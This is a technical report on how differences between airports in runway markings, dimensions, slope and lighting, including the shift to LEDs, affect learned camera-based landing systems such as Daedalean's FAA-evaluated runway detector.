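# How differences between airports affect learned runway and terrain perception

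## How a camera-based landing system finds a runway

A camera-based landing system uses images from an onboard camera to work out where an aircraft is relative to a runway. Airliners can already land themselves by following radio signals from an instrument landing system (ILS), a group of antennas beside the runway, but a complete automatic landing requires category III, the most exacting grade of ILS. Few airports can justify the cost. According to Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing*, an undated article from an Airbus research unit, Airbus aircraft operate from nearly 4,000 airports, of which fewer than 1,000 have an ILS of any kind and fewer than 100 have category III. Satellite navigation needs no antennas beside the runway, but jamming, false signals and outages can disrupt it. A camera-based system can work without either kind of signal,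 provided the runway is one that a pilot could also see.

The system also needs software that recognises runways, which do not all look alike. Developers now generally use a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from adjusting a very large set of numbers to fit example images instead of from rules written by an engineer. The network may work well at the airports in its example images and badly at others, where the markings, lights, surface or surroundings differ.

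### One image, step by step

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes a camera-based landing system in enough detail to trace how it processes a single image. The Swiss company Daedalean built the system and studied it with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 with the camera under its right wing flew approaches to several Florida runways while FAA staff watched the system's output.

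The camera takes six colour images a second, each of 3000 × 4096 pixels. A neural network, the runway detector, draws a box around anything in the image that it classifies as a runway. Conventional software then links the boxes from successive images into tracks, and offers a runway for selection only after a set number of detections. This costs a little time. If the rule demands five detections in a row and the network misses the runway in one image out of twenty, the average wait is 5.84 images, or just under a second. (The prototype in Florida was slower. Its computer could run the detector only every 1.4 seconds, and in hard turns the system lost the runway for a few seconds.)

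Once the intended runway has been selected, by the pilot or from the flight plan, the software enlarges the box around it to three times the size, crops the image to that box and rescales the crop to 128 × 128 pixels. The next network, which Balduzzi and colleagues call the runway extractor, receives only this crop. Most of the crop shows the area around the runway, so the extractor's input also includes the airport's surroundings.

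The extractor estimates six quantities from the crop. Two are the coordinates of the vanishing point, where the two long edges of the runway would meet in the image if extended. Three are angles, including the angle between those edges, and the last is a distance in pixels that determines where the threshold lies. There are six quantities because the goal is to find the aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation relative to the runway, which has six components. Three describe position (for example, distance, sideways deviation and angle above the runway), and three describe the direction in which the aircraft points and tilts.

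Balduzzi and colleagues rejected the four corners of the runway as features because trees can hide a corner, and because a small error at one corner changes the angle between the edges, which the altitude estimate depends on. They also wanted features that standards keep the same across runways, so that the method could work on runways in general.

The extractor consists of four networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. Each network produces six estimates and a measure of their uncertainty, and the system averages the estimates. When the networks' estimates disagree, the training data may have covered that kind of image poorly.

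None of the later steps are learned. A fixed formula, the pose converter, turns the six quantities and the runway's width into a pose. A Kalman filter, a standard method for smoothing noisy measurements, then combines each new pose with a prediction from a model of how an aircraft descends, weighting each according to its uncertainty. The output, like an ILS display, shows how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the intended path and how far above or below it.

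This division of labour lets the viewer check the pose visually. The display can draw the estimated runway edges over the camera image. If the outline fits the runway and the database has the correct runway dimensions, the pose is correct.

### Why one camera needs the runway's width

A camera image records the direction of each visible point but not its distance. If a runway were 50% wider, longer and farther away, and the aircraft were 50% higher above it, light would enter the lens at the same angles and the image would be identical. Training cannot remove this ambiguity because the image does not contain the missing information. The system therefore needs a known length from another source. Daedalean's system uses the width of the selected runway, which it takes from an onboard database.

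The relation is simple for an aircraft lined up with the runway. Let W be the width in metres, d the distance to the threshold, and θ the angle, in radians, that the threshold spans from side to side as seen from the aircraft. Half the width divided by the distance is the tangent of half the angle, and for small angles the tangent is almost equal to the angle itself, which gives

d ≈ W ÷ θ

A runway 30 metres wide spans about 0.0162 radians, a little under one degree, from one nautical mile (1,852 metres). A runway 45 metres wide spans the same angle from 2,778 metres. If the software mistook the wider runway for the narrower one at that distance, it would calculate both the distance and the height of the aircraft as two thirds of their true values. On a three-degree approach, it would put the aircraft at 97 metres when the true height was about 146. The calculated approach angle would still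 be correct, since it depends on the ratio of height to distance. In one of the Florida approaches, a slightly wrong runway width in the database caused a smaller error of the same kind.

Errors in measuring the angle matter most far from the runway. By the same formula, a small error in θ changes the distance estimate by about that error times d² ÷ W. For a 30-metre runway, an error of 0.0001 radians changes the estimate by about 46 metres at two nautical miles and about one metre at 0.3 nautical miles.

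Some designs do not take the runway width from a database. The network in the Acubed article estimated distance directly from the image, typically to within a few per cent of the true value on simulated approaches. Given the geometry, it must have derived the scale from regularities in its training images, such as the usual runway widths or marking sizes, so its estimate would be less accurate at an airport that departs from them. Acubed lists runway dimensions among the extra inputs that should improve performance across airports.

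### Known runways and unknown ones

Developers state in advance their system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of constraints under which it is designed to operate (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026). The ODD in that paper, *LARD 2.0*, which presents a public collection of synthetic runway images, covers approaches from 6,000 down to 280 metres before the threshold, within three degrees to either side, in good weather, to runways with piano keys, the row of stripes at the threshold. Daedalean's ODD covers distances from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles and approach angles between 2.5 and 8 degrees, by day, with the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility above 4 kilometres. The runway must have a hard surface, clearly visible centreline and designation markings, and an entry in the database.

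Thousands of runways fit such a description, but the training images come from only a few of them. Daedalean collected its data at 14 airports in Europe and the United States. Balduzzi and colleagues checked the data and found no runways wider than 50 metres and no desert surroundings. A 60-metre-wide runway in a desert, at noon in perfect visibility, meets every stated limit, yet its images differ systematically from the training images. This kind of difference between the images a model learned from and those it processes in use is called distribution shift.

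The usual statistical argument for trusting a network compares its average error on a sample of images, E_in, with its expected error on all images that could arise, E_out. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the two differ by less than some margin ε, which shrinks as the sample grows. The argument assumes that the sample comes from the same distribution as the images in service. When the aircraft flies to a kind of runway that the sample left out, the images come from a new distribution, and the inequality still holds only for the old one.

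A larger set of images does not necessarily cover more airports. At six images a second, a million images take about 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and all of them could come from the same few airports. Consecutive images are also nearly identical. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the extractor's errors on approaches in the training set stayed correlated for roughly three seconds, so about 18 consecutive images provide little more independent evidence than a single image.

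How developers divide their images therefore decides what a test result means. The usual practice is to keep three sets. The network adjusts itself to the training set; the developers use the validation set to compare versions and choose among them; the test set stays locked away until the end, since a set that has guided choices no longer gives an unbiased score. Daedalean had over 200,000 annotated real images and 30,000 synthetic ones, and put about 85 per cent into training. It then built several validation sets of about 2,000 images each, and these differ greatly in difficulty:

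- One held real images picked at random from the same recordings as the training images. Some lay a fraction of a second away from a training image, so a good score was almost a foregone conclusion.
- Other sets held whole landing sequences that training had left out, at Buochs in Switzerland, Brno in the Czech Republic and in Florida. The images were new but the runways were known. A set like this consists of held-out approaches, and it indicates how the system might do on another day at a place where Daedalean had already gathered data.
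- A further set held approaches to runways that training had left out altogether.

Only the last bears on a new destination, and even then a stricter test would use different airports, because two runways at one airport can share surroundings, surface and paint. Bougacha and colleagues split their images by airport, using about half of the 260 airports for training and half for testing, so every test image comes from a held-out airport, meaning one the network did not see in training. Daedalean did not build a final test set, explaining that the system was still in its design phase and that collecting and annotating the data would have taken too much time and money. Its published accuracy figures are therefore validation results, although the Florida flights included Vero Beach, an airport absent from training.

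### What a wrong position can lead to

Aviation engineers grade each possible failure by its worst credible effect, as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Balduzzi and colleagues graded the failures of the same system in two uses. In the first, a pilot flying by day in clear weather reads the guidance on a display and can look out of the window. In the second, the guidance goes to the autopilot of an aircraft with no pilot in the loop. Balduzzi and colleagues graded this second use only as an example, and the FAA project did not cover it.

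| Failure of the guidance | Pilot reads the display | Fully autonomous landing |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance lost, and the system reports it | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance lost without warning | Minor | Hazardous |
| Guidance wrong, and the system reports it | Minor | Minor |
| Guidance wrong without warning | Major | Catastrophic |

An undetected position error is rated catastrophic because the aircraft could fly under control into the ground, with loss of life. If the error is detected, the rating drops to minor, since the aircraft can break off the approach or switch to another method of landing. Nearly all the risk therefore comes from errors that look like good guidance. An unfamiliar airport can cause these in several ways, and the fault tree in the FAA report includes locking onto the wrong runway or an object that is not a runway, and wrong dimensions in the database.

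The grading also determines how much proof an authority will expect. Development assurance levels run down from A, the strictest. Balduzzi and colleagues assign the guidance function level C with a pilot and level A without one.

### Where the technology stands in late 2026

Acubed's *Airbus Validates Computer Vision-Based Technologies to Increase Safety Through Automation* reports that a commercial aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously in 2020 under Airbus's ATTOL project. CORDIS's *Improving image processing for airplane landing systems* reports that image processing in the European project IMBALS detected the runway in clear weather from almost 6 kilometres away and gave accurate positions over the last 3 kilometres. It also reports that Airbus confirmed an autopilot could use these positions.

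Products have come more slowly. In June 2026 Airbus presented its Vision Landing Application at the VivaTech fair in Paris. The system analyses runway features from onboard cameras and is meant to provide an additional, independent source of position at airports without advanced ground equipment. Airbus' *Computer vision, automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrow's cockpits* (2026) calls it "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". The presentation was an explanatory demonstration, as the Spanish technology site Xataka pointed out, and no aircraft landed. Airbus plans a fully automated gate-to-gate flight on an A350 test aircraft, under a project called Optimate, before it decides whether to turn the research into a product.

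A roadmap from about 2022 on an old Daedalean website scheduled certification of visual landing guidance as a pilot aid for 2023 and of an emergency automatic landing function for 2024. The company instead prioritized PilotEye, which detects other aircraft but not runways. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported in June 2025 that the FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, had completed two of four audits and that certification should follow by the end of the year. An undated article by the US pilots' association AOPA also describes PilotEye as undergoing certification by both authorities, and quotes a prediction that Daedalean's traffic detection will probably be the first safety-critical product in civil aviation to use machine learning. Neither the companies' own statements nor the trade press report that any authority has certified a learned runway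 detector.

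## Runway markings and dimensions in different countries

Runways look broadly alike around the world because national rules draw on a common text, *Annex 14, Aerodromes* (2018). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, publishes the annex, which mixes binding standards with recommended practices. The United States has its own document, the FAA's *Standards for Airport Markings* (2020), which airports must follow when certain federal grants or passenger charges pay for the work. Otherwise the FAA treats conformity as voluntary. A runway can therefore differ from those a network was trained on because the rules allow variation or because the airport has not followed them.

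### Which markings a runway has

The FAA sets a runway's minimum markings by the kind of approach it serves. Visual runways have no straight-in instrument approach, which is a published procedure that leads a pilot directly to the runway on instruments. Non-precision and precision runways both have one, but only precision runways allow approaches in visibility below three quarters of a mile (1.2 km).

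| Marking | Visual | Non-precision | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designation (the runway's number) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Centreline, minimum width | 30 cm | 45 cm | 90 cm |
| Threshold stripes | Only for faster aircraft or international commercial traffic | Yes | Yes |
| Aiming point | Only for faster aircraft, on runways of 1,280 m or more | On instrument runways of 1,280 m or more | Yes |
| Touchdown zone | No | No | Yes |
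| Edge lines | Where part of the pavement may be unusable | Where part of the pavement may be unusable | Yes |

Airports may add markings beyond the minimum. The two ends of a runway can also fall into different classes, and the runway then looks different from each direction.

These differences matter most for detection. If nearly all the runways in the training images have threshold stripes, a network may learn to depend on them and miss a small visual runway that has only a number and a thin centreline. Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *LARD*, the predecessor of the LARD 2.0 image collection, by excluding runways without stripes from their task.

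The Florida flights included runways of all three classes. Vero Beach, which was not used in training, has a visual runway 23 metres wide and a precision runway 32 metres wide. Balduzzi and colleagues report good guidance on both, though not on every approach. The eighteen total approaches are too few to separate the effect of the markings from that of light, surroundings or runway size.

### What the markings reveal about width

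A runway's designation is its magnetic direction in tens of degrees, with L, C or R added for parallel runways. The FAA's numerals are mostly 18.3 metres tall. The centreline consists of 36.5-metre stripes separated by 24.3-metre gaps, and airports shorten both near the middle of the runway to make the pattern fit.

Threshold stripes run lengthwise, side by side, starting 6 metres beyond the threshold. Each is 45.7 metres long and 1.75 metres wide, and the gaps are as wide as the stripes, except for a double gap in the middle. The aiming point is a pair of solid white bars farther along, one on each side of the centreline. The FAA ties both markings to the width of the runway:

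| Runway width | Number of threshold stripes | Width of each aiming-point bar | Space between the bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.3 m (60 ft) | 4 | 3.7 m | 8.8 m |
| 22.9 m (75 ft) | 6 | 4.6 m | 11.0 m |
| 30.5 m (100 ft) | 8 | 6.1 m | 14.6 m |
| 45.7 m (150 ft) | 12 | 9.1 m | 21.9 m |
| 61.0 m (200 ft) | 16 | 9.1 m | 21.9 m |

On runways up to 45.7 metres wide, each aiming-point bar is a fifth of the runway's width, and the space between the bars is just under half. Seen from the front, the aiming point on a narrow runway is therefore a scaled-down copy of the one on a wide runway, so it cannot be used to judge the true width. Lengths along the runway do not shrink with its width, so they could provide the scale, but a pilot or camera on a three-degree approach sees them foreshortened about nineteenfold. A bar 45.7 metres long appears only as tall as an upright object 2.4 metres high.

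The number of stripes is a better clue, because software that could count them could work out the runway's width without a database. Resolution limits this in Daedalean's design. The runway fills about a third of the extractor's 128-pixel-wide crop, or 43 pixels, and each stripe on a 45.7-metre runway covers fewer than two pixels. The stripes would merge into a pale block and be barely countable.

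A network can also misjudge a runway's width from the number of threshold stripes. The FAA replaced its threshold marking scheme with ICAO's in 2010, but AIM's *Runway Markings* (2017), a chapter of the US manual for pilots, still described two patterns, one with eight stripes and one in which the number of stripes depends on the runway's width. Suppose a network had learned to associate eight stripes with a 30.5-metre runway. On a 45.7-metre runway with the eight-stripe pattern, the detector's box would be correct, but the pose estimate would put the aircraft at two thirds of its true distance.

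### Where ICAO and the FAA differ

Two other sources help with the comparison. The Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Visual Aids For Navigation* (2019) is a national standard that refers to Annex 14, and *ICAO recommended Airport Signs, Runway and Taxiway Markings*, from the website Aviation Thrust, summarizes ICAO's scheme.

| Feature | ICAO scheme | FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Single-digit designations | Two digits, as in 09 | No leading zero, as in 9 |
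| Distance from threshold to aiming point | Set by landing distance, in four bands (Aviation Thrust) | 311 m preferred |
| Touchdown-zone markings | One to six pairs, by landing distance; two patterns (Aviation Thrust) | Groups of one, two and three bars, with fewer groups on shorter runways |
| Markings on light pavement | Black outline described as an improvement (Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji) | Black outline required for most runway markings |
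| Priority where runways cross | Three classes of runway (Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji) | Five classes of runway |

The aiming point affects the pose if a system measures position from it. Ducoffe and colleagues define the aircraft's distance in their collection this way, and they assume the aiming point is 300 metres beyond the threshold. The FAA allows airports to shift the aiming point bars by up to 61 metres where runways cross. On a three-degree approach, an unrecognised shift of that size changes the calculated height by about 3.2 metres. A system that measures from the threshold avoids this error.

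Touchdown-zone markings repeat about every 150 metres, so a learned system could use them to judge distance, but they are unreliable for this because their pattern varies between standards. ICAO allows either plain pairs of bars or groups of one, two and three. The FAA uses groups and leaves them out near the runway's midpoint so that pilots do not confuse them with the markings for the opposite direction. A network that had learned distances from one pattern could misjudge them on the other.

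Colour varies less. Both the FAA and the Fijian authority require white for runway markings and yellow for taxiway markings. White paint stands out poorly on pale pavement, so the FAA requires a black border at least 15 centimetres wide around most runway markings on concrete of any age, and its general guide extends this to asphalt more than two years old. Without the border, markings on concrete have much weaker edges and are harder to find, so a network trained mainly on outlined markings could be less accurate on them.

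In places where frost lifts the pavement, American airports may paint each marking as a set of strips 10 to 20 centimetres wide with bare pavement between them. From the air the strips merge, and if the strips and gaps are equally wide, the marking's brightness is halfway between that of the paint and that of the bare pavement. The FAA warns that such markings are harder to see and bans them on category II and III runways. The Fijian standard also permits striped markings in place of solid ones.

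Military runways can also differ from civil ones. Britain has a separate regulation for markings at military aerodromes, *Permanent Fixed Wing Aerodrome*. Some former military runways now serve civil traffic, and they can be much wider than runways built for civil use.

### Width, slope and the illusion of height

Pilots judge height partly from the shape of the runway ahead, and an unusual width or slope can mislead them. For a viewer above the extended centreline of a level runway, the angle φ at which the two edges converge in the image depends only on the runway's width W and the viewer's height h:

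tan(φ ÷ 2) = W ÷ 2h

From 100 metres up, the edges of a 45-metre runway appear to converge at about 25 degrees, and those of a 30-metre runway at about 17. The wider runway would look the same as the narrower one does, with edges converging at about 17 degrees, from 150 metres up. A pilot used to 45-metre runways may therefore feel too high above the narrower one, descend, and end up too low. An unusually wide runway has the opposite effect.

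A runway's slope changes how steep the approach looks. A 2 per cent upslope tilts the runway by 1.1 degrees, so a pilot on a normal three-degree path sees the surface at 4.1 degrees. The approach looks too steep, and the pilot is again tempted to fly lower. If the runway slopes down by the same amount, the viewing angle is 1.9 degrees and the aircraft seems too low.

A network that estimates distance directly could be misled by runway width, as pilots can. In Daedalean's design, a wrong database entry causes the same kind of error, as happened on the 32-metre runway at Vero Beach. Balduzzi and colleagues found that the system slightly underestimated distance and height there, while the approach angle stayed within 0.3 degrees. An autopilot following that angle would stay on the right path, but any action timed by height, such as raising the nose before touchdown, would come too early.

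An error in the runway's slope does change the calculated approach angle. Daedalean's system also reads the slope from the database and uses it to correct the height and angle. Without that correction, the system would measure a three-degree approach to the rising runway described above as 4.1 degrees.

The network could also misjudge the pose on a sloped runway. The edges of a level runway meet at the horizon, whereas those of the rising runway meet 1.1 degrees above it. A network trained mostly on level runways might learn to place the vanishing point on the visible horizon, which would cause an error in the pose estimate for a sloped one. To measure the effects of width and slope, a developer would have to render one airport repeatedly and change only one of them at a time. The Florida flights cannot be used to isolate these effects because the runways also differed in many other ways.

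None of the six quantities that the extractor estimates depends on where the runway ends, but length still affects accuracy because the extractor locates the vanishing point by extending the visible edges. For a level runway of length L seen from distance d, those edges cover a fraction L ÷ (d + L) of the way from the threshold to the vanishing point in the image. At two nautical miles, this is about 21 per cent for the 975-metre runway at Sebastian, another of the Florida airports, and 38 per cent for the 2,229-metre runway at Vero Beach. The same small error in the direction of an edge therefore moves the estimated vanishing point farther on the shorter runway. In the LARD collection, which labels a runway by its four corners, length also determines where the two far corners lie.

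### Crossing and converging runways

Where two runways cross, the markings of the more important one continue through the intersection, while the other has a gap in its centreline and sometimes in its edge lines. The FAA ranks runways by approach category, with category III first and visual runways last. For software looking for the less important runway, the crossing runway also adds long, straight edges at a different angle. The gaps and extra edges make line finding harder, because the software has fewer correct lines to fit and more wrong ones to reject.

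Some runways start from the same place and diverge in a V. The airport then has to paint the number of the less important runway farther along than usual. The FAA calls this layout undesirable and advises airports to rebuild it, because pilots can take off from the wrong runway. The layout also makes the runways harder for a camera-based system to detect. Their bounding boxes overlap, and a crop centred on either runway contains edges and markings of both. If the extractor combines an edge from each, the pose estimate uses the wrong angle between the edges.

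### Finding the painted lines

Ducoffe and colleagues cite earlier work on detecting runway markings with deep neural networks. In *Runway vs. Taxiway*, Ganeriwala, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt a taxiway method to runways, starting with ALINA, an algorithm that labels taxiway lines in video. ALINA searches a fixed trapezoid in the image for pixels of the right colour and traces the line through them, without using a neural network. Its developers had validated it on 60,249 taxiway frames.

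For runways, Ganeriwala and colleagues changed ALINA's colour thresholds from yellow to white and selected the search area by hand, but the results improved only a little. ALINA missed segments of line, in one case because of the propeller, and in another image it labelled the right-hand line but not the left. It often marked the horizon or other background as a runway line. Shadows, tyre marks and changes in the surface also made detection harder. The researchers show examples of these failures but give no error rate.

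They then trained AssistNet, a small neural network that classifies images as showing a runway or a taxiway. An early version, built with 500 images, kept confusing the two. The researchers added more varied images, raised the resolution and cropped out the horizon and surrounding land so that the network would rely on the lines. Accuracy on the validation images reached 99.5 per cent, though the network still made some errors where taxiway markings were faded or partly hidden.

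AssistNet only sorts images into two classes, so that figure does not show that it can find runway lines. The algorithm that would label the lines has not yet been built. Ganeriwala and colleagues also report no separate score for airports left out of training. They designed the network to rely on white and yellow paint, so faded or discoloured markings at a new airport would weaken that cue.

### Quantities that do not depend on the paint

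Daedalean's designers instead tied the extractor's outputs to standardised features, for which Balduzzi and colleagues give the FAA's marking standard as an example. The six quantities depend on two straight, parallel edges and a threshold, which are among the most stable features on any runway and are present whether the threshold has 4 stripes or 16. The quantities do not depend on the position of the aiming point or the pattern of the touchdown zone.

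The choice gives each output the same meaning everywhere, but the network still has to find the features in pixels, and markings help it do so. The edge can also be ambiguous. On many visual and non-precision runways, the only edge is the boundary between pavement and ground. On an extra-wide runway, the usable strip ends at painted lines, which the FAA limits to 61 metres apart, with more pavement outside them. For example, the full pavement might be 75 metres wide while the database gives the marked width of 61 metres. If the extractor follows the edge of the pavement instead of the painted lines, the calculated distance and height will both be about 19 per cent too small, even though the outline on the display fits the pavement exactly.

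## Approach and runway lights, and the change to LEDs

At night, a runway's paint is barely visible from two nautical miles away, so pilots and camera-based systems have to find the runway by its lights. The layout of these lights depends on the country, the kind of approach the runway serves and what the airport could afford, so two runways with identical paint can look quite different after dark.

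### Lights before the threshold

Approach lights lead up to the runway and help the pilot switch from reading the instruments to looking outside. American airports with an ILS mostly use one of two layouts. ALSF-2 is a high-intensity system for category II and III landings, and MALSR is a cheaper medium-intensity system for category I. Britain and many other countries use a pattern that the British researcher E. S. Calvert devised in the 1940s.

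| Layout | Usual length | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| ALSF-2 | 730 m | Bars of five white lamps every 30 m, crossbars at 150 and 300 m, red bars on both sides of the inner 300 m, flashers farther out |
| MALSR | 730 m | Bars of five white lamps every 60 m out to 430 m, one crossbar at 300 m, then five flashers |
| Calvert | 900 m | Centreline lights every 30 m and five crossbars that get shorter towards the runway |
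| ICAO simple system | 420 m | One row of lights with a crossbar at 300 m |
| None | – | Darkness up to the threshold, sometimes with a flashing light at each corner |

Calvert's centreline also indicates distance. Its lights are single over the 300 metres nearest the runway, double over the next 300 and triple beyond that.

Pilots often notice the flashers first. They fire in sequence towards the runway, each one twice a second. A camera would mostly miss them. Daedalean and the FAA limited each exposure to 5 milliseconds in their test flights, so any one flasher would appear in only about one image in a hundred.

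### Lights on and beside the runway

White lamps run along both edges of the runway, usually about 60 metres apart, though on instrument runways the ones near the far end are yellow. Green lamps mark the threshold and red lamps mark the end. Runways for low-visibility landings also have lamps set into the centreline and the touchdown zone.

Any of these lights may be off. At many small American airports, the pilot turns them on by clicking the radio's transmit button, and they go out after 15 minutes. One night in 2017, an Air Canada crew lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco while one of the airport's parallel runways was closed and dark except for a lighted X.

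Edge lights stand slightly outside the runway's edge. The FAA allows a gap of up to 3 metres, so the two rows beside a 30-metre runway can be 36 metres apart. If Daedalean's extractor used those rows as the runway's edges and the database listed the runway as 30 metres wide, the calculated distance and height would both be 17 per cent too small. With the same offset on a 45-metre runway, the error would be 12 per cent.

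Many runways also have lights that show the approach angle. The current type, PAPI, is a row of four units beside the runway. Each unit looks white from above a set angle and red from below it, and a pilot on the correct path sees two white and two red. The older VASI has two bars, one farther along the runway, and on the correct path the near bar looks white and the far one red. A camera could use either type to check the approach angle without relying on the runway's width, but the software would need to know how the airport had set the units. At London City, for example, two white and two red mean 5.5 degrees. Daedalean and the FAA designed for runways without PAPI.

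### The same approach at three airports

An aircraft on a three-degree approach is 194 metres above the threshold when it is two nautical miles away. From there, at an American hub with a 2,500-metre runway and ALSF-2 approach lights, the runway takes up 1.2 degrees of the camera's vertical view. The approach lights take up another 0.7 degrees below it, which is more than a third of the lit pattern's height. At a British airport with a runway of the same size, Calvert approach lights take up almost a full degree and have five crossbars, compared with two in ALSF-2. A small airfield with a 1,200-metre runway and no approach lights appears as two rows of white dots that begin at a green line, with only black below it.

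At either of the larger airports, the crop that Daedalean's extractor receives would include the whole approach-light system as well as the runway. A network trained only on American airports could mistake one of Calvert's crossbars for the threshold. If it chose the crossbar 300 metres before the threshold, the system would calculate the right height but place the aircraft 300 metres too close to the runway, and it would measure a three-degree approach as 3.3 degrees. This error is geometrically possible, but no published test of a runway detector compares approach-light layouts.

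### From filament to LED

Airports are also replacing incandescent lamps with light-emitting diodes (LEDs). In an incandescent lamp, current heats a tungsten filament to roughly 2,900 kelvin, and the hot metal emits a continuous spectrum that peaks in the infrared at about 1 micrometre. Only around a tenth of the energy is emitted as visible light. An LED produces light when electrons in a semiconductor drop across a fixed energy gap, which confines the light to a narrow band of wavelengths. White LEDs usually combine a blue diode with a phosphor that turns some of the blue into yellow and red, and they emit almost no infrared.

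A green incandescent light is a white lamp behind a filter that passes a fairly wide band of wavelengths, whereas a green LED emits a narrow band. *Light-Emitting Diodes in Airfield Lighting Applications* (Hu, Mofle et al., 2022), a review of 39 works for the FAA, found that the purer colours of LEDs generally help pilots tell signal lights apart, especially in fog or haze. People with some forms of colour blindness did better with green LEDs but worse with yellow ones. The effect on a camera depends on its colour filters, and few cameras respond to colour as the eye does. When dimmed, a filament cools and its white light turns orange, while an LED keeps nearly the same colour.

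According to Hu and colleagues, an incandescent lamp usually fails all at once, but an LED can fade until it is too dim to see. An LED may also give off too little heat to melt the snow on its cover, so some airports need lamps with heaters.

### The infrared precedent

The change to LEDs has already caused trouble for enhanced flight vision systems (EFVS), which show the pilot a live picture from a sensor, usually infrared, that can reveal lights through haze or darkness. At first, American pilots could use this picture in place of natural vision only down to 100 feet above the touchdown zone. The FAA's 2016 rule, *Revisions to Operational Requirements for the Use of Enhanced Flight Vision Systems*, allowed them to use it below that height. In its *EFVS Newsletter June 2022*, the FAA reported that infrared sensors had performed best with incandescent approach lights, and warned that pilots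 might have to abandon approaches to runways with LEDs.

SAFE's *Airspace Nightlights* (2015), an article for flight instructors, mentions a possible remedy, a proposal to build infrared emitters into the bulbs. It also reports that over 700,000 LEDs were already in use, many of them at larger airports. NBAA (2025), the US business aviation association, reported that Savannah and Las Vegas had added emitters to the approach lights of certain runways. However, the FAA said in its *EFVS Newsletter July 2026* that it had no plans for emitters in any of its LED bulbs, and that the heaters in some cold-climate systems might not get warm enough to substitute for them.

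The FAA began converting its medium-intensity approach lights to LEDs in early 2024. By March 2025 it had converted 28 of 1,032 systems and expected to finish in the early 2030s (*EFVS Newsletter March 2025*). In February 2026 an FAA official told a committee of the standards body RTCA that installation would resume in March at 12 to 15 systems a month, all MALSRs (RTCA, *59th Meeting Minutes*, 2026). At that rate, the remaining 1,004 systems would take five and a half to seven years, assuming none had been converted since March 2025. The FAA's *March 2026 EFVS Newsletter* lists a runway at each of Los Angeles, Dallas Love Field and Houston Intercontinental for upcoming conversion. Some airports own their approach lights and will convert them separately. Minnesota has 21 of these airport-owned systems (AirTAP, *Highlights from the 2025 Airport Lighting Conference in Pittsburgh*).

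Pilots therefore need to know which lamps a runway has. The FAA adds a remark to the airport's entry in its Chart Supplement, but according to the RTCA minutes, this can take up to two months after installation. The type of lamp can also affect whether a flight may depart. Some operators have EFVS credit, which lets them dispatch a flight or begin an approach when visibility is below the normal limit. The FAA warned in its March 2025 newsletter that it may reduce or refuse this credit where an infrared sensor has to detect LEDs.

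Manufacturers have turned to sensors that also record visible light. Universal Avionics claims that its multispectral camera lets pilots identify LED lights in low visibility, according to AIN's *Universal's ClearVision Adapts to Airport Lighting Changes* (2024).

### Flicker and other risks for visible-light cameras

LEDs emit plenty of visible light, so an ordinary colour camera can detect them even though an infrared camera cannot. The infrared case is still relevant to learned systems because sensors that had worked at these runways became less effective, even though the runways kept their shape and paint. A runway detector trained on images of incandescent lights might likewise do worse with LEDs because of their colour or brightness. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

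Many LED fixtures dim by switching on and off faster than the eye can follow. Hu and colleagues note that pilots of single-propeller aircraft can see strobing at certain settings, depending on the number, width and speed of the propeller's blades. A camera might record strobing even without a propeller, because its shutter also opens and closes at intervals.

Suppose a lamp pulses 100 times a second and is lit for 2 of every 10 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond exposure that begins at a random moment will catch the whole pulse 30 per cent of the time, part of it 40 per cent of the time, and none of it 30 per cent of the time. At 1,000 pulses a second, every exposure covers five full cycles, so this variation disappears.

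With the slower lamp, the dark images might follow a regular pattern. If a camera takes exactly six images a second, the lamp completes 16⅔ cycles between images, so the camera keeps capturing the same three points in the cycle. For most starting points, the lamp would then be missing from every third image. If all the lamps pulsed together and the detector had no other cues, it could never meet a requirement for five detections in a row. Small drifts in timing would break up the pattern, and a longer exposure would help but add blur.

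### Learned systems in the dark

Daedalean designed its system for daytime use only, but the second Florida test flight continued past sunset. On the first of seven evening approaches to Sebastian, the system began giving guidance 1.4 nautical miles from the runway. This distance shrank as the light faded, though it stayed above one nautical mile even when the runway was barely visible in the camera image. At the last landing, back at Melbourne, the detector did not find the runway, although the FAA's pilots could see it. The camera's fixed aperture and short exposure made its images darker than the pilots' view, so the failure cannot be attributed to the runway lights.

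*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) gives more systematic figures for a related task, steering along the runway after touchdown. It compares five small networks that estimate how far an aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points. All the images came from a flight simulator and showed one runway, at Grant County International Airport in Washington State. Four of the networks were each trained on a single condition, and the fifth was trained on all four. The table gives their mean squared error, summed over the two estimates; lower is better.

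| Training images | Morning test | Afternoon test | Overcast test | Night test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The three daytime conditions are nearly interchangeable, but the network trained on afternoon images had an error 21 times as large at night, which means its typical mistakes were four to five times as big. Night images are also harder in themselves, since even the network trained on them had an error of 21.6. Adding daytime images to the training set reduced this to 15.7.

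Lights may have affected these results. To keep the networks small, the developers of the models shrank each image to 8 × 16 pixels, computing each pixel from only the brightest 16 of the 256 pixels in its block. The brightest points on a runway are often paint by day and may be lamps at night. The comparison does not separate the effect of the lamps from that of the darkness, and approach lights have little bearing on it because the aircraft has already landed.

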